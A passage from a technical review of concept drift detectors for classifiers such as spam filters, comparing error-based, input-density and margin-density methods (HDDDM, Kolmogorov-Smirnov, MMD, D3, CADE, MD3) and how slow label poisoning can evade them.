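All these detectors rely on drift making the model less accurate. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that drift can leave the error rate unchanged, but consider this very rare and not a priority, since the model still performs just as well. That is reasonable if the aim is to maintain overall accuracy, but less reassuring if an attacker wants to change how the model treats a few specific messages.

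Real drift can leave the error rate unchanged. For example, a spam filter might ignore the sender's country and let through a certain kind of advertisement. Two countries send equal amounts of this mail, and at first only the mail from one of them is spam. If later only the mail from the other is spam, the relation between messages and labels has changed, but the filter makes as many mistakes as before.

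Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) that every limited family of two-class models has such blind spots. They measure a family's flexibility by its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs, there is a real drift that changes neither the best model in the family nor its error rate.

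The proof is by counting. A set of m inputs has 2^m possible labellings, but the models can produce at most (em/d)^d of them, where e is about 2.718, and the number of mistakes can take m + 1 values. With d = 1 and nine inputs, there are 512 labellings and at most 244 combinations of a model and a number of mistakes. Two different labellings must therefore share the same best model and the same number of mistakes, so the error rate does not change if the stream switches from one to the other.

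Conversely, errors can rise even though the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Points on a plane belong to one class if their two coordinates have the same sign and to the other class if the signs differ. The stream first contains only points on the left half of the plane, where a horizontal line separates the classes perfectly. It then contains only points on the right half, where the same line misclassifies every point, although the rule that assigns the labels has not changed.

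Changes in label noise also mislead the detectors. If annotators become careless, the measured error rate rises even if the best decision boundary hasn't moved. According to the 2022 paper, if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant and the learning algorithm finds the best model given enough data, the error rate rises exactly when retraining would help. Random label flips break the first condition because they raise the lowest achievable error rate.

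In their 2023 study, Hinder and colleagues also tested the detectors on streams of six 250-example blocks, with changes in the inputs between most blocks and one real drift. They divided each block in half and counted the alarms. On streams based on electricity prices, an ensemble of nearest-neighbour classifiers with DDM caught the real drift in about 96% of runs, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 5.4 of the seven half-blocks where nothing had changed. A single rule-based classifier with ADWIN averaged only one such false alarm but caught the real drift in about a third of runs. These drifts were sudden, so slow ones of the same final size would probably have been harder to catch.

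False alarms also damage the model if each one triggers a reset. Hinder and colleagues found that, on streams without drift, more frequent resets made models less accurate, and most models needed about 200 examples to recover from a reset.

### When the labels are false

Poisoned labels distort the error rate itself. Suppose the model's true error rate is e and the attacker flips a random share f of the labels. If the model has not yet learned from them, the measured error rate is

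e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = e + f(1 − 2e)

If a model misclassifies 5% of messages and an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, the measured error rate rises to 14%, which a detector should flag. But if the attacker repeatedly mislabels the same kind of message, the model learns to predict the false labels. The measured error rate then falls while the true error rate rises.

A patient attacker can keep the rise in the measured error rate small. Suppose 2% of an organisation's mail consists of 20 equally common kinds of message, and the attacker starts mislabelling one more kind each week. If each weekly retraining fully absorbs the new false labels, the measured error rate is never more than 0.1 percentage points above normal. After 20 weeks and one last retraining, it is back to normal, although the true error rate has risen by two percentage points.

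The usual retraining after an alarm can also concentrate the poison, because DDM builds its new model from the examples between the warning and the alarm. Suppose random label flips caused the whole rise in the first row of the table, while the model's true error rate stayed at 10%. Flipped labels would make up about 2.6% of the stream up to the alarm, but about 9% of the roughly 290 examples used for retraining.

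Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested error-based detectors on poisoned internet-of-things traffic. They trained five stream classifiers on IoTID20, a dataset of network records for detecting intrusions, and altered a fixed share of the training examples, from 0% to 100%. One attack replaced labels with a different class at random. The other kept the labels but shifted each feature by up to 10% of its range. As a defence, they also trained a second version of each classifier on extra examples altered in the same way. The attacks did not build up gradually, and even the one they called mild affected 40% of the data.

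EDDM raised more alarms than DDM or ADWIN, but few coincided with the poisoning. None fell on an altered example in the label-flipping runs, and at most one did in the feature-noise runs. The highest count was 24 alarms, for an ensemble called Leveraging Bagging with noise in 40% of the examples, and one of those alarms coincided with an altered example.

These overlap figures are hard to interpret. When the attack flipped every training label, Leveraging Bagging raised ten alarms with no overlap, but any alarm in that training stream would have had to fall on a flipped label. The alarms and the altered examples therefore probably came from different streams. Exact overlap is also a strict test for detectors that normally react with a delay.

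The total number of alarms is more informative, but it did not track the poisoning either. When the attack flipped 40% of the labels, the count rose from 0 to 15 for Leveraging Bagging but fell from 13 to 3 for another ensemble, Adaptive Random Forest. A third ensemble, Streaming Random Patches, raised 2 alarms in one run and 13 in another, both without poisoning or the defence. The simplest classifier, a Hoeffding tree, raised 13 alarms both on clean data and with 40% of labels flipped. Its accuracy was 94.2% in both cases, and its other scores match those of a model that assigns every record to the most common class. Such a model makes the same mistakes however the attacker changes its training data, as long as the most common class stays the same, so its errors can't reveal the attack.

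## Detecting drift from the density of the inputs

A detector can ignore labels and predictions and instead compare the *input density* of new data, meaning how the inputs are spread over the feature space, with that of a reference. For a spam filter, the features might include a message's length, its number of links and the hour it arrived. This kind of detector needs no labels, so false labels cannot affect it.

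### HDDDM

Ditzler and Polikar, in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, introduced a detector called HDDDM that works on batches. For each feature it builds one histogram of the new batch and one of the reference, both with about √N bins, where N is the number of examples in the batch. If p is a bin's share of the new batch and q is its share of the reference, the Hellinger distance for that feature is

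√(Σ(√p − √q)²)

with the sum running over all bins. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and √2 for histograms that don't overlap. HDDDM averages it over all features.

The alarm depends on how much this average has changed since the previous batch. HDDDM takes the size of the change and compares it with

mean + γ × standard deviation

of the changes recorded since the last alarm, where γ sets the sensitivity. If the new change is larger, HDDDM raises an alarm and the new batch becomes the reference. Otherwise it merges the new batch into the reference.

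This rule suits sudden changes better than slow ones. Suppose a feature's average rises by the same amount with every batch. The average in the merged reference rises about half as fast, so the distance grows by a similar amount each time. Each increase looks normal compared with the previous ones because the drift has already raised the threshold.

Sethi and Kantardzic list HDDDM among the unsupervised detectors, but its best-known results used labels. In Ditzler and Polikar's main test, the squares of a checkerboard alternate between two classes, and the board turns about every 20 time steps. They ran HDDDM on each class separately, and with γ = 1 it detected 97% of the turns in one class and 94% in the other. Without the labels, the points cover the board in the same way before and after a turn, so HDDDM has no change to detect. On the unlabelled data, it correctly raised no alarm in 87%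 of the time steps.

### How averaging dilutes a small change

Suppose a filter records 100 yes-or-no features of each message, and one of them shifts from a 50/50 split to 51/49. The Hellinger distance for that feature is

√((√0.51 − √0.50)² + (√0.49 − √0.50)²) ≈ 0.01

The other 99 features have a distance of zero, so the average is about 0.0001.

Those figures leave out sampling noise. Two batches of 1,000 messages from the same 50/50 distribution have an average Hellinger distance of about 0.018, nearly twice the distance the shift produces. If the features are independent, the average over all 100 features is also about 0.018, with a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between pairs of batches. The shift raises this average by less than 0.00002, even less than the noise-free figure suggests, because random differences mask part of the real difference.

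The operator would need batches of about 1.8 million messages for the shift to raise the average by 3 standard deviations. Watching only the affected feature would take about 45,000 messages. An operator who doesn't know which feature to watch could test all 100 separately, which would take about 88,000 messages with a threshold strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. Menelaus, a software library that includes HDDDM, stores the distance for each feature so that users can find which features are drifting.

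HDDDM's finer histograms make the distance noisier. With 31 bins, two batches of 1,000 from the same distribution are typically about 0.12 apart on an evenly spread feature. But fine bins help if the new data fall where there was hardly any before. Moving 0.1% of all messages into an empty bin gives a distance of about 0.03, three times the distance from the 51/49 shift, which moves 1% of messages.

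### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also compares one feature at a time, but needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of examples whose value is at most x. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new versions of F,

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

and raises an alarm if D exceeds c√((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. The constant c depends on the permitted false-alarm rate and is about 1.95 for a rate of 0.001.

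*Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (dos Reis, Flach and colleagues, 2016) used that rate on streams. Its method keeps the model's training data as a fixed reference and repeats the test for every feature after each new example. With windows of 100 examples, D must exceed 0.28, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in normally distributed data. With windows of 500, D must exceed 0.12, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations.

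Results on one of their datasets show why a fixed reference helps detect slow change. The dataset contains 1,600 recordings of five people repeatedly typing the same password, and the researchers expected people to type faster with practice. They first applied the test to a naive Bayes classifier's estimated class probabilities. When they compared neighbouring windows, the test never triggered retraining, and the classifier identified the typist 48% of the time, no better than one that was never updated. With a fixed reference, accuracy rose to 72%. Testing the features themselves raised it to 74%, but required labels for 44% of the stream instead of 25%.

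On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with seasonal patterns, the feature tests triggered so much retraining that the system requested labels for 98% of the stream. A method that detects drift without labels can still use up a labelling budget if each alarm leads to a request for labels.

Testing more features also produces more chance alarms. At a rate of 0.001 per test, a detector that tests 100 independent features has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. For 100 features and windows of 100, the correction raises the threshold for D from 0.28 to 0.35.

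### Maximum mean discrepancy

Tests on single features miss changes in how features occur together. Suppose half of all messages contain a link and half come from a new sender, and at first the two are unrelated. Later, every message from a new sender contains a link and no other message does. Each feature is still split 50/50, so HDDDM and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would not detect the change.

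*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares whole examples. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it with a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two examples are. If x and x′ are old examples and y and y′ are new ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In the link example, let k be 1 if two messages match on both features and 0 otherwise. Two old messages match with probability 1/4, two new ones with probability 1/2, and an old and a new one with probability 1/4. MMD² is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 − 2/4 = 1/4, whereas it would be 0 if the distribution had not changed.

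For numerical data, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Other kernels can miss some differences. For example, Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

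A *permutation test* shows whether a measured MMD is larger than chance would explain. The detector computes MMD between the old and new samples, then pools the examples, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD again. It repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original MMD. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles, and with exactly 999, the original MMD must be larger than every shuffled result.

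*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) proves that thresholds set this way control the false-alarm rate at any sample size. According to *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026), the rate is exact if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Mail messages are often not independent. If ten near-identical messages arrive together, they usually land in the same window, but shuffling scatters them across both groups. The shuffled groups then differ less from each other than the real windows do, so the test gives too many false alarms.

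If, during gradual drift, a share a of the new data comes from D1 and the rest from D0, the MMD between the new data and a reference from D0 is a times the MMD between D1 and D0. In the link example, the MMD is 0.5 after the change is complete, but only 0.005 when a is 1%. Detecting the 1% mixture with a permutation test would take windows of about 270,000 messages at a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

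*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) gives a threshold that works for any distribution and needs no shuffling. This threshold is much more conservative and would need windows of about 1.7 million inputs in this example.

Computing MMD means comparing every pair of examples, and two windows of 270,000 examples each contain about 146 billion pairs. Kalinke and colleagues reduce the work by storing the stream in buckets that double in size, along with running totals of the similarities within and between buckets. Their algorithm tests for a change only at the borders between buckets and keeps only a sample of the older data. It had the best balance of missed changes and false alarms on all six datasets, and on four of the six when changes had to be detected quickly.

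MMD is not always the better choice when there are many features. Kalinke and colleagues note that its power to detect a change falls as the number of features grows, and cite earlier work in which groups of single-feature detectors often did better than multivariate ones. Dos Reis and colleagues used only single-feature tests because multivariate tests need larger samples, though they acknowledge that multivariate tests might catch changes theirs would miss. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee good performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

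### Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates

An operator may also want to know which messages caused an alarm. A *kernel density estimate* helps by placing a small bump at each example and averaging the bumps. If the old data consist of n examples x1 to xn, their estimated density at a point x is

(k(x, x1) + … + k(x, xn)) / n

with k scaled so that each bump has a total volume of 1. Subtracting the estimate for the new data gives a map of the change, positive where the old data are denser and negative where the new data are. Gretton and colleagues derive the same map from MMD, apart from the scale. They call it the *witness function*.

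Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a point to its kth closest example in a reference set of n examples. If a ball of volume V around the point just reaches that example, the density is roughly k/(nV). Sethi and Kantardzic describe a related detector, Degree of Drift, that uses distances without calculating density. It finds each new example's nearest neighbour in the previous batch and raises an alarm if the distances grow by more than a set amount. It should work well if new data appear in an empty region, but would miss poison placed where there are already many examples, because the distances there are small. It also compares only consecutive batches, which makes slow change hard to detect.

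Estimates of local density become unreliable as features are added. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides a tenth as long in two dimensions, 63% as long in ten and 95% as long in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a neighbourhood with enough examples to estimate a density covers almost the full range of every feature.

### D3: telling old data from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones. If it can, the distribution has changed. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called D3. D3 holds 100 old examples and the 10 that came after them, labels the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a logistic regression to predict these labels, without using the examples' true classes.

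D3 then computes the classifier's *AUC*, the probability that a random new example gets a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell new examples from old ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly. If the AUC is 0.70 or higher, D3 raises an alarm and drops the old examples. Otherwise, it drops the 10 oldest and waits for 10 more.

The threshold is too high for most slow poisoning. Even if the classifier could recognise every poisoned message, the clean ones among the new examples would still look like the old ones. With a poisoned share of a, the AUC could therefore be at most about

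0.5 + a/2

so the attacker would have to poison 40% of the new data to bring it to 0.70. The small windows also rule out slow drift. A steady drift in one normally distributed feature would have to reach about 0.013 standard deviations per example, more than a hundred times the rate of 0.0001.

Lowering the threshold would not help much with so few new examples. A score unrelated to age would reach an AUC of 0.70 by chance about 2% of the time, or roughly once in 500 examples if the tests were independent. Larger windows would reduce this noise.

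Gözüaçık and colleagues tested D3 on eight datasets, with a decision tree that they reset after each alarm. The tree was most accurate with D3 on five datasets and with ADWIN on the other three. This is weaker evidence for D3 than it seems, because the researchers chose D3's settings after trying many on these datasets but left the other detectors at their defaults. They also measured the tree's accuracy, not whether the alarms matched real changes.

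Logistic regression can use only linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge. In the link example, it would miss the change completely because neither feature's average has changed. A decision tree could learn that links and new senders now occur together.

### Density in a learned representation

A neural network can compress many features into a few, and a detector can then measure distances in the smaller space. *CADE*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, does this for malware and network attacks. Unlike the detectors above, the method needs labelled training data, but it can test new examples without labels.

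CADE trains an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an example and then tries to reconstruct it. A second training goal, the contrastive loss, pulls examples of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes different classes apart. After training, CADE takes the average position of each class as its centre and records how far the training examples lie from it. For a new example at distance d from the centre, the drift score for that class is

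|d − median distance| / MAD

The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) measures how much the distances in that class typically vary, and CADE multiplies it by a constant. Suppose two classes both have a median distance of 2, but after this scaling the MAD is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. An example 4 units from both centres scores 4 for the tighter class and 2 for the looser one. CADE flags an example if its lowest score over all classes is above 3.5, so it would not flag this one.

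Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families. They left one family out of training at a time and checked whether CADE flagged it as new. The network reduced 1,340 features to 7. CADE had an average F1 score of 0.96, where F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are new with the share of new samples flagged. The same autoencoder scored 0.72 without the contrastive loss, which uses the family labels, so most of the benefit came from the labels.

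CADE's learned space makes distances more useful in high dimensions, but CADE misses changes that affect only features the encoder ignores, because the new examples map to the same places as the old ones. Training the network to reconstruct its inputs discourages the encoder from ignoring features, but does not ensure that it keeps those the deployed classifier relies on. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes a variant called HCC that replaces the decoder with a classifier, which ties the compressed space more closely to the task.

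Sparse training data cause false alarms. When Yang and colleagues held out one family, the training set contained few examples of two others, and CADE flagged many later variants of those two as new. On a collection of Windows malware, CADE's F1 score fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.87 with fifteen, mainly because more samples from known families had drifted. Flagging these samples counted as an error because the test was for new families, although the samples might still interest an analyst.

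CADE also judges each example by itself. In a slow drift, every example could stay below the threshold of 3.5 while the average distance rose. An operator could catch this by feeding the distances into a running total such as CUSUM.

CADE's use of class centres is a further weakness, because *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that noisy or adversarial examples can affect centre-based methods too. Yang and colleagues chose centres because outliers in the training data can easily distort distances to the nearest example, and the same 2026 paper also found that centres worked better than nearest neighbours in a similar detector. CADE assumes that its training data contain no poisoned or mislabelled examples, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study attacks on CADE in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

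### Harmless alarms and invisible changes

A change in input density does not reliably show whether a particular model will be affected. Sethi and Kantardzic give an example of two classifiers trained on different features of the same data, where the same shift leaves one unaffected and makes the other fail completely. A detector that compares only the inputs cannot distinguish these cases, so they propose monitoring the classifier's margin instead. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs similarly notes that tests on single features give equal weight to features the model does not use and features it relies on.

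Important changes can also affect too few inputs to be detected. If 0.1% of mail consists of password-reset messages and an attacker changes them all, the largest gap in any feature's cumulative distribution is at most 0.001. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need windows of about 7.6 million messages to detect a gap of that size at a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

None of these methods can detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, however much data they have. Ditzler and Polikar give an example in which two clusters of points, one for each class, move around a circle. After half a turn, each cluster is where the other began, so the label at each position has flipped. Yet the Hellinger distance for the unlabelled data is back at its minimum.

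False "not spam" reports have the same effect because they leave the mail unchanged. The operator can still look for them by comparing messages recently labelled legitimate with those labelled legitimate earlier. If spammers have relabelled enough spam, the recent group will contain more messages that look like spam. This check uses the recorded labels but does not assume they are correct.

The main advantage of these methods is that they don't depend on the model being right. Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier may confidently assign an example of an unknown class to a known one. A detector that looks for uncertain predictions would miss such examples when they lie far from the decision boundary, but they may still be detectable by their distance from the training data.

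Monitoring input density could have caught the attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues without any labels. In one version, the attack messages made up 2% of the mail and were about 300 times as long as the average message. If legitimate mail is almost never that long, the Hellinger distance between histograms of message lengths for clean and attacked mail would be about 0.14. Between two clean batches of 10,000 messages, with 100 evenly filled bins, the distance would be about 0.07 and vary by only about 0.005.

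## Detecting drift from the classifier's margin

Sethi and Kantardzic's detector, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), tracks the share of incoming examples that fall in what they call the *margin*, the region where the classifier's predictions are uncertain. Computing this share, the *margin density*, requires no labels. Unlike input density, it depends on the classifier, so changes in features that the classifier doesn't use don't affect it.

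### What counts as the margin

A linear *support vector machine*, or SVM, gives each input x a score of w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Inputs with positive scores go into one class and those with negative scores into the other. Training looks for a boundary with a wide strip around it, and lets a few training examples fall inside the strip at a cost. The strip is the margin, and it contains every input with

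|w·x + b| ≤ 1

If 30 of the latest 500 messages score between −1 and 1, the margin density is 0.06.

Other classifiers need a substitute for this strip. For logistic regression, MD3 counts an example as inside the margin if the estimated probabilities of the two classes differ by no more than a set amount, usually 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a message is inside the margin if its estimated chance of being spam is between 25% and 75%. Decision trees may give only a class, so Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 of them, each on a random half of the features, and apply the same rule to the average of their predictions. If each tree gives only a class, a message is inside the margin when at least five trees differ from the majority.

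An example shows why margin density might reveal harm. Suppose a spam filter starts each message at −1.5, then adds 1.5 for clumsy English and 1.5 for an unfamiliar sender. Spam usually has both signs and scores 1.5, while legitimate mail usually has neither and scores −1.5. If spammers start writing fluent English, their messages still come from unfamiliar senders, so they score 0. That is the middle of the margin, so margin density rises.

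Now suppose the filter ignores the sender and adds 3 for clumsy English. Polished spam then scores −1.5, so the filter confidently lets it through and the margin density stays the same. MD3 therefore relies on the classifier spreading its weight over many features and on harmful changes showing up near the decision boundary.

### From a count to an alarm

MD3 begins with a labelled training set and finds its normal margin density by *cross-validation*. It splits the set into parts (five in the experiments), trains a classifier on all but one, and measures the margin density and accuracy on the part left out. It repeats this for each part, then stores the mean and standard deviation of both measures as its reference.

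Once the stream starts, MD3 keeps an exponentially weighted moving average of the margin density, M, as ECDD does with errors. Each new example counts as 1 if it is inside the margin and 0 if not, and has a weight of 1/N, so a larger N gives the average a longer memory. MD3 suspects drift when

|M − Mref| > θσ

where Mref and σ are the reference mean and standard deviation. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest a θ between 0 and 3, and used 2.

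MD3 asks for labels only at this point, by default for the next N examples. If the classifier's accuracy on them is more than θ standard deviations below its reference accuracy, MD3 retrains the classifier on these examples and computes a new reference. Otherwise, it discards the labels and keeps the old classifier and reference, so a lasting but harmless change could trigger repeated requests for labels.

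### A slowly rising margin density

Suppose the reference density is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, θ is 2 and N is 500, and the true density starts to rise by 0.00001 with each example. MD3 raises an alarm when its moving average passes 0.14. The true density reaches 0.14 after 4,000 examples, but the moving average trails a steady rise by about 500 examples, so the alarm comes after about 4,500, when the true density is about 0.145. Random variation would usually trigger the alarm hundreds of examples earlier.

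The reference stays fixed while this happens, so small increases add up. But the delay depends heavily on σ, which MD3 estimates from only five values. Such an estimate can easily be a third too low or too high, which would move the alarm to about 3,200 or 5,800 examples.

The label check may then fail to confirm a real drift. Suppose the reference accuracy is 95% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so MD3 retrains only if accuracy on the next 500 examples is below 93%. The margin now holds an extra 4.8% or so of all mail. If the filter misclassifies half of that extra mail, its true accuracy is 92.6%, just below the limit. Accuracy measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so MD3 would confirm the drift only about 60% of the time. Otherwise it would need more labels.

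### Shifts towards the boundary and away from it

Sethi and Kantardzic first tried the signal on artificial data with two classes. They trained a classifier on 500 examples, changed the distribution and drew 500 more. The table gives each change in the signal, first for a linear SVM and then for an ensemble of two decision trees. It also gives the Hellinger distance that HDDDM uses, rescaled from 0 to 1.

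| Change in the data | Change in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts across the boundary | 0.19 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shift away from the boundary | 0 / 0 | −0.04 / 0 | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the boundary | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.58 |
| All features shift together, far from the margin | 0.50 / 0.50 | −0.05 / 0 | 0.69 |
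| Only an irrelevant feature shifts | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0 | 0.27 |
| Classes that began close together shift | 0.41 / 0.41 | −0.72 / −0.19 | 0.82 |

Margin density works best on the two equal shifts, one towards the boundary and one away from it. Only the shift towards the boundary increased the error rate. Margin density clearly separates the two cases, while the Hellinger distance is 0.58 for both. The last row shows why MD3 checks for both increases and decreases in margin density. The two classes were close together at first, so the margin was crowded, and the harmful drift emptied it.

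When all the features shifted together, the error rate rose by 0.50 but margin density barely changed. The examples had moved past the margin to the wrong side, where the classifier confidently mislabeled them. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare in practice and suggest using a separate method that looks for examples unlike any earlier ones. That assumption may be reasonable for natural drift, but an attacker could deliberately keep examples outside the margin.

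Once the classifier is fixed, margin density depends only on the inputs, so, like input density, it misses any change in P(Y|X) alone. MD3 can track P(Y|X) only if the inputs change too, although Sethi and Kantardzic describe it as tracking P(Y|X) indirectly.

### How much warning it gives

In another experiment, Sethi and Kantardzic compared margin density with the average uncertainty of all predictions. They used 20 features, 15 of which helped distinguish the classes, and shifted a growing number of features in one class. Average uncertainty began to rise when one useful feature had shifted. Margin density did not change until six had shifted, when it jumped by 0.5. The error rate jumped by the same amount when seven had shifted.

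Margin density jumps because, although more trees change their votes as the features shift, an example counts toward it only when enough trees disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic treat the earlier rise in uncertainty as a false alarm because the classifier was making no more mistakes than before. That is sensible if the change stops there. But if an attacker or slow natural drift were altering one feature after another, average uncertainty would have given much earlier warning than margin density, which would have moved only one step before the errors increased.

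### Sudden drifts in real datasets

For a more realistic test, Sethi and Kantardzic took six static datasets, including handwritten digits, wine measurements and bank records. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then, from the midpoint onwards, swapped the values of some features with one another in one class. They swapped the most informative quarter of the features to create harmful drift, and the least informative quarter to create harmless drift.

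One evaluation compared two versions of MD3, one using an SVM and one using an ensemble of trees, with HDDDM and a detector that had access to every label. An SVM made the predictions in every case, so the comparison isolated the detectors. The evaluation also changed HDDDM to use a sliding window instead of separate batches, so the results do not describe the original HDDDM exactly.

All the detectors found the harmful drift in all six datasets. Both versions of MD3 averaged about 91.8% accuracy, one percentage point below the fully labelled detector. HDDDM averaged 91.9% and was slightly more accurate than either version of MD3 on the Bank and Adult datasets.

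In the runs with harmful drift, each version of MD3 gave one false alarm and HDDDM gave six. In the runs with harmless drift, MD3 gave none and HDDDM gave twelve. MD3 therefore wasted fewer labels in this experiment, but it did not keep the classifier more accurate.

Every drift happened all at once at the midpoint, so the experiment did not test gradual drift. Each drift also changed the inputs, which gave both methods something to detect without labels.

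### Spam, phishing and network attacks

Sethi and Kantardzic also used four security datasets that already contained drift: two of spam, one of phishing websites and one of network attacks. They did not know when the drifts occurred, so they counted an alarm as false if the label check did not lead to retraining. The percentages in the first five columns are accuracies.

| Dataset | Never retrained | Fully labelled | MD3, SVM | MD3, ensemble | HDDDM | Labels requested, MD3 / HDDDM |
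|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 18.9% / 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 12.6% / 21.9% |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 5.3% / 21.3% |
| NSL-KDD | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 7.9% / 15.8% |

On average, the SVM version of MD3 was 1.3 points less accurate than the fully labelled detector, and the ensemble version was 0.9 points less accurate. Each version gave two false alarms across the four datasets, compared with seven for HDDDM.

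MD3 saves fewer labels than it appears to, because the 5% to 19% it requested excludes the first 15% of each dataset, which the researchers had already labelled for training. With that portion included, the operator would have labelled about 20% to 31% of the data.

HDDDM did better on the phishing data. It led to two retrainings, as did the fully labelled detector, while MD3 detected only one drift. MD3 never gave more than two alarms on any of these datasets, so the averages are based on very few events. A single early, late or missed alarm can change a result by several points, as happened on the spam data, where HDDDM used as many labels as MD3 but its alarm came too late.

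MD3's threshold is stricter than a θ of 2 suggests, which probably helps explain its few false alarms. On the spam data, each part of the cross-validation contained about 186 messages. With N at 500, the moving average varies only as much as a plain average of 999 messages. If the parts differed only by chance, the threshold would be about 4.6 times the moving average's standard deviation. A threshold that high also makes a slow rise harder to detect.

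Sethi and Kantardzic also tested MD3 on two longer streams that are common benchmarks for drift detectors. On electricity prices, the SVM and ensemble versions reached 66.9% and 67.7% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for HDDDM, and requested half as many labels. On forest cover records, the SVM version reached 71.3%, HDDDM 74.9% and the ensemble version 75.4%. The fully labelled detector reached 74.2%, less than the ensemble version, so detecting drift from accuracy does not guarantee the best retraining schedule.

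### When a few features decide

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the assumption about spread-out weights by using MD3 with *L1 logistic regression*, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the classifier relies on a few features.

On the phishing data, MD3 then detected no drift, so accuracy stayed at 86.9%, the same as for a classifier that is never retrained. On SpamAssassin, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 85.3%. Sethi and Kantardzic report that accuracy also suffered on the spam dataset, but the 87.8% there is slightly higher than the ordinary SVM version's 87.3%. Accuracy on the network data barely changed. Concentrated weights can therefore make MD3 fail, but they clearly did so on only two of the four datasets.

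MD3 worked again when the researchers put L1 logistic regression inside an ensemble, with each member trained on different features. Four other detection models gave similar results, with no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but a test on only four datasets could easily miss a moderate difference.

The width of the margin mattered less, unless it was very narrow. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend settings from 0.25 to 0.75 for the ensemble. At 0.05, MD3 missed the drift in the phishing data because too few examples fell inside the margin. With 20 trees casting whole votes, a margin that narrow would contain only examples with tied votes.

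### Two independent tests

Cloudera Fast Forward Labs tested MD3's threshold without the label check. Its researchers shuffled about 495,000 forest cover records and introduced three sudden changes, starting with the most important features. They compared windows of 35,000 records and retrained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, after every alarm.

With θ at 1, the threshold gave five alarms and used 42% of the labels, but missed three windows in which accuracy had changed significantly. Cumulative accuracy was two points lower than with retraining after every window. With θ at 2, the value that Sethi and Kantardzic used, the threshold missed seven such windows. A chi-squared test on the same margin densities missed none, but it gave ten alarms, four of them false, and used 77% of the labels. The windows that count as drifted depend on when each system last retrained, so these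 counts are only roughly comparable.

The chi-squared test was more sensitive because the windows were large. At the 5% significance level, windows of 35,000 samples are enough to detect a rise in margin density from 10% to 10.5%. An operator looking for slow poisoning might want that sensitivity, while one who only wants to know when to retrain might not.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Detecting Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Andre (2023) tested gradual drift on artificial streams of 100,000 examples, using the first 30,000 for training. Each stream had a single drift, either sudden or spread over 500 to 20,000 examples. The detectors checked batches of 10,000 examples, with no labels after the training portion and no retraining.

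MD3 with an SVM and the recommended settings found every drift without delay or false alarms on the two streams from the Agrawal generator. On a third stream, SEA, it also gave false alarms before the drift. An earlier version of MD3, which uses a fixed threshold instead of a number of standard deviations, gave no false alarms on any stream, but it missed the drift in one Agrawal stream, and its delay on the other two streams doubled when the drift was slowest. Andre could improve the results by adjusting the thresholds, but only by testing them on a known drift, which an operator would not have.

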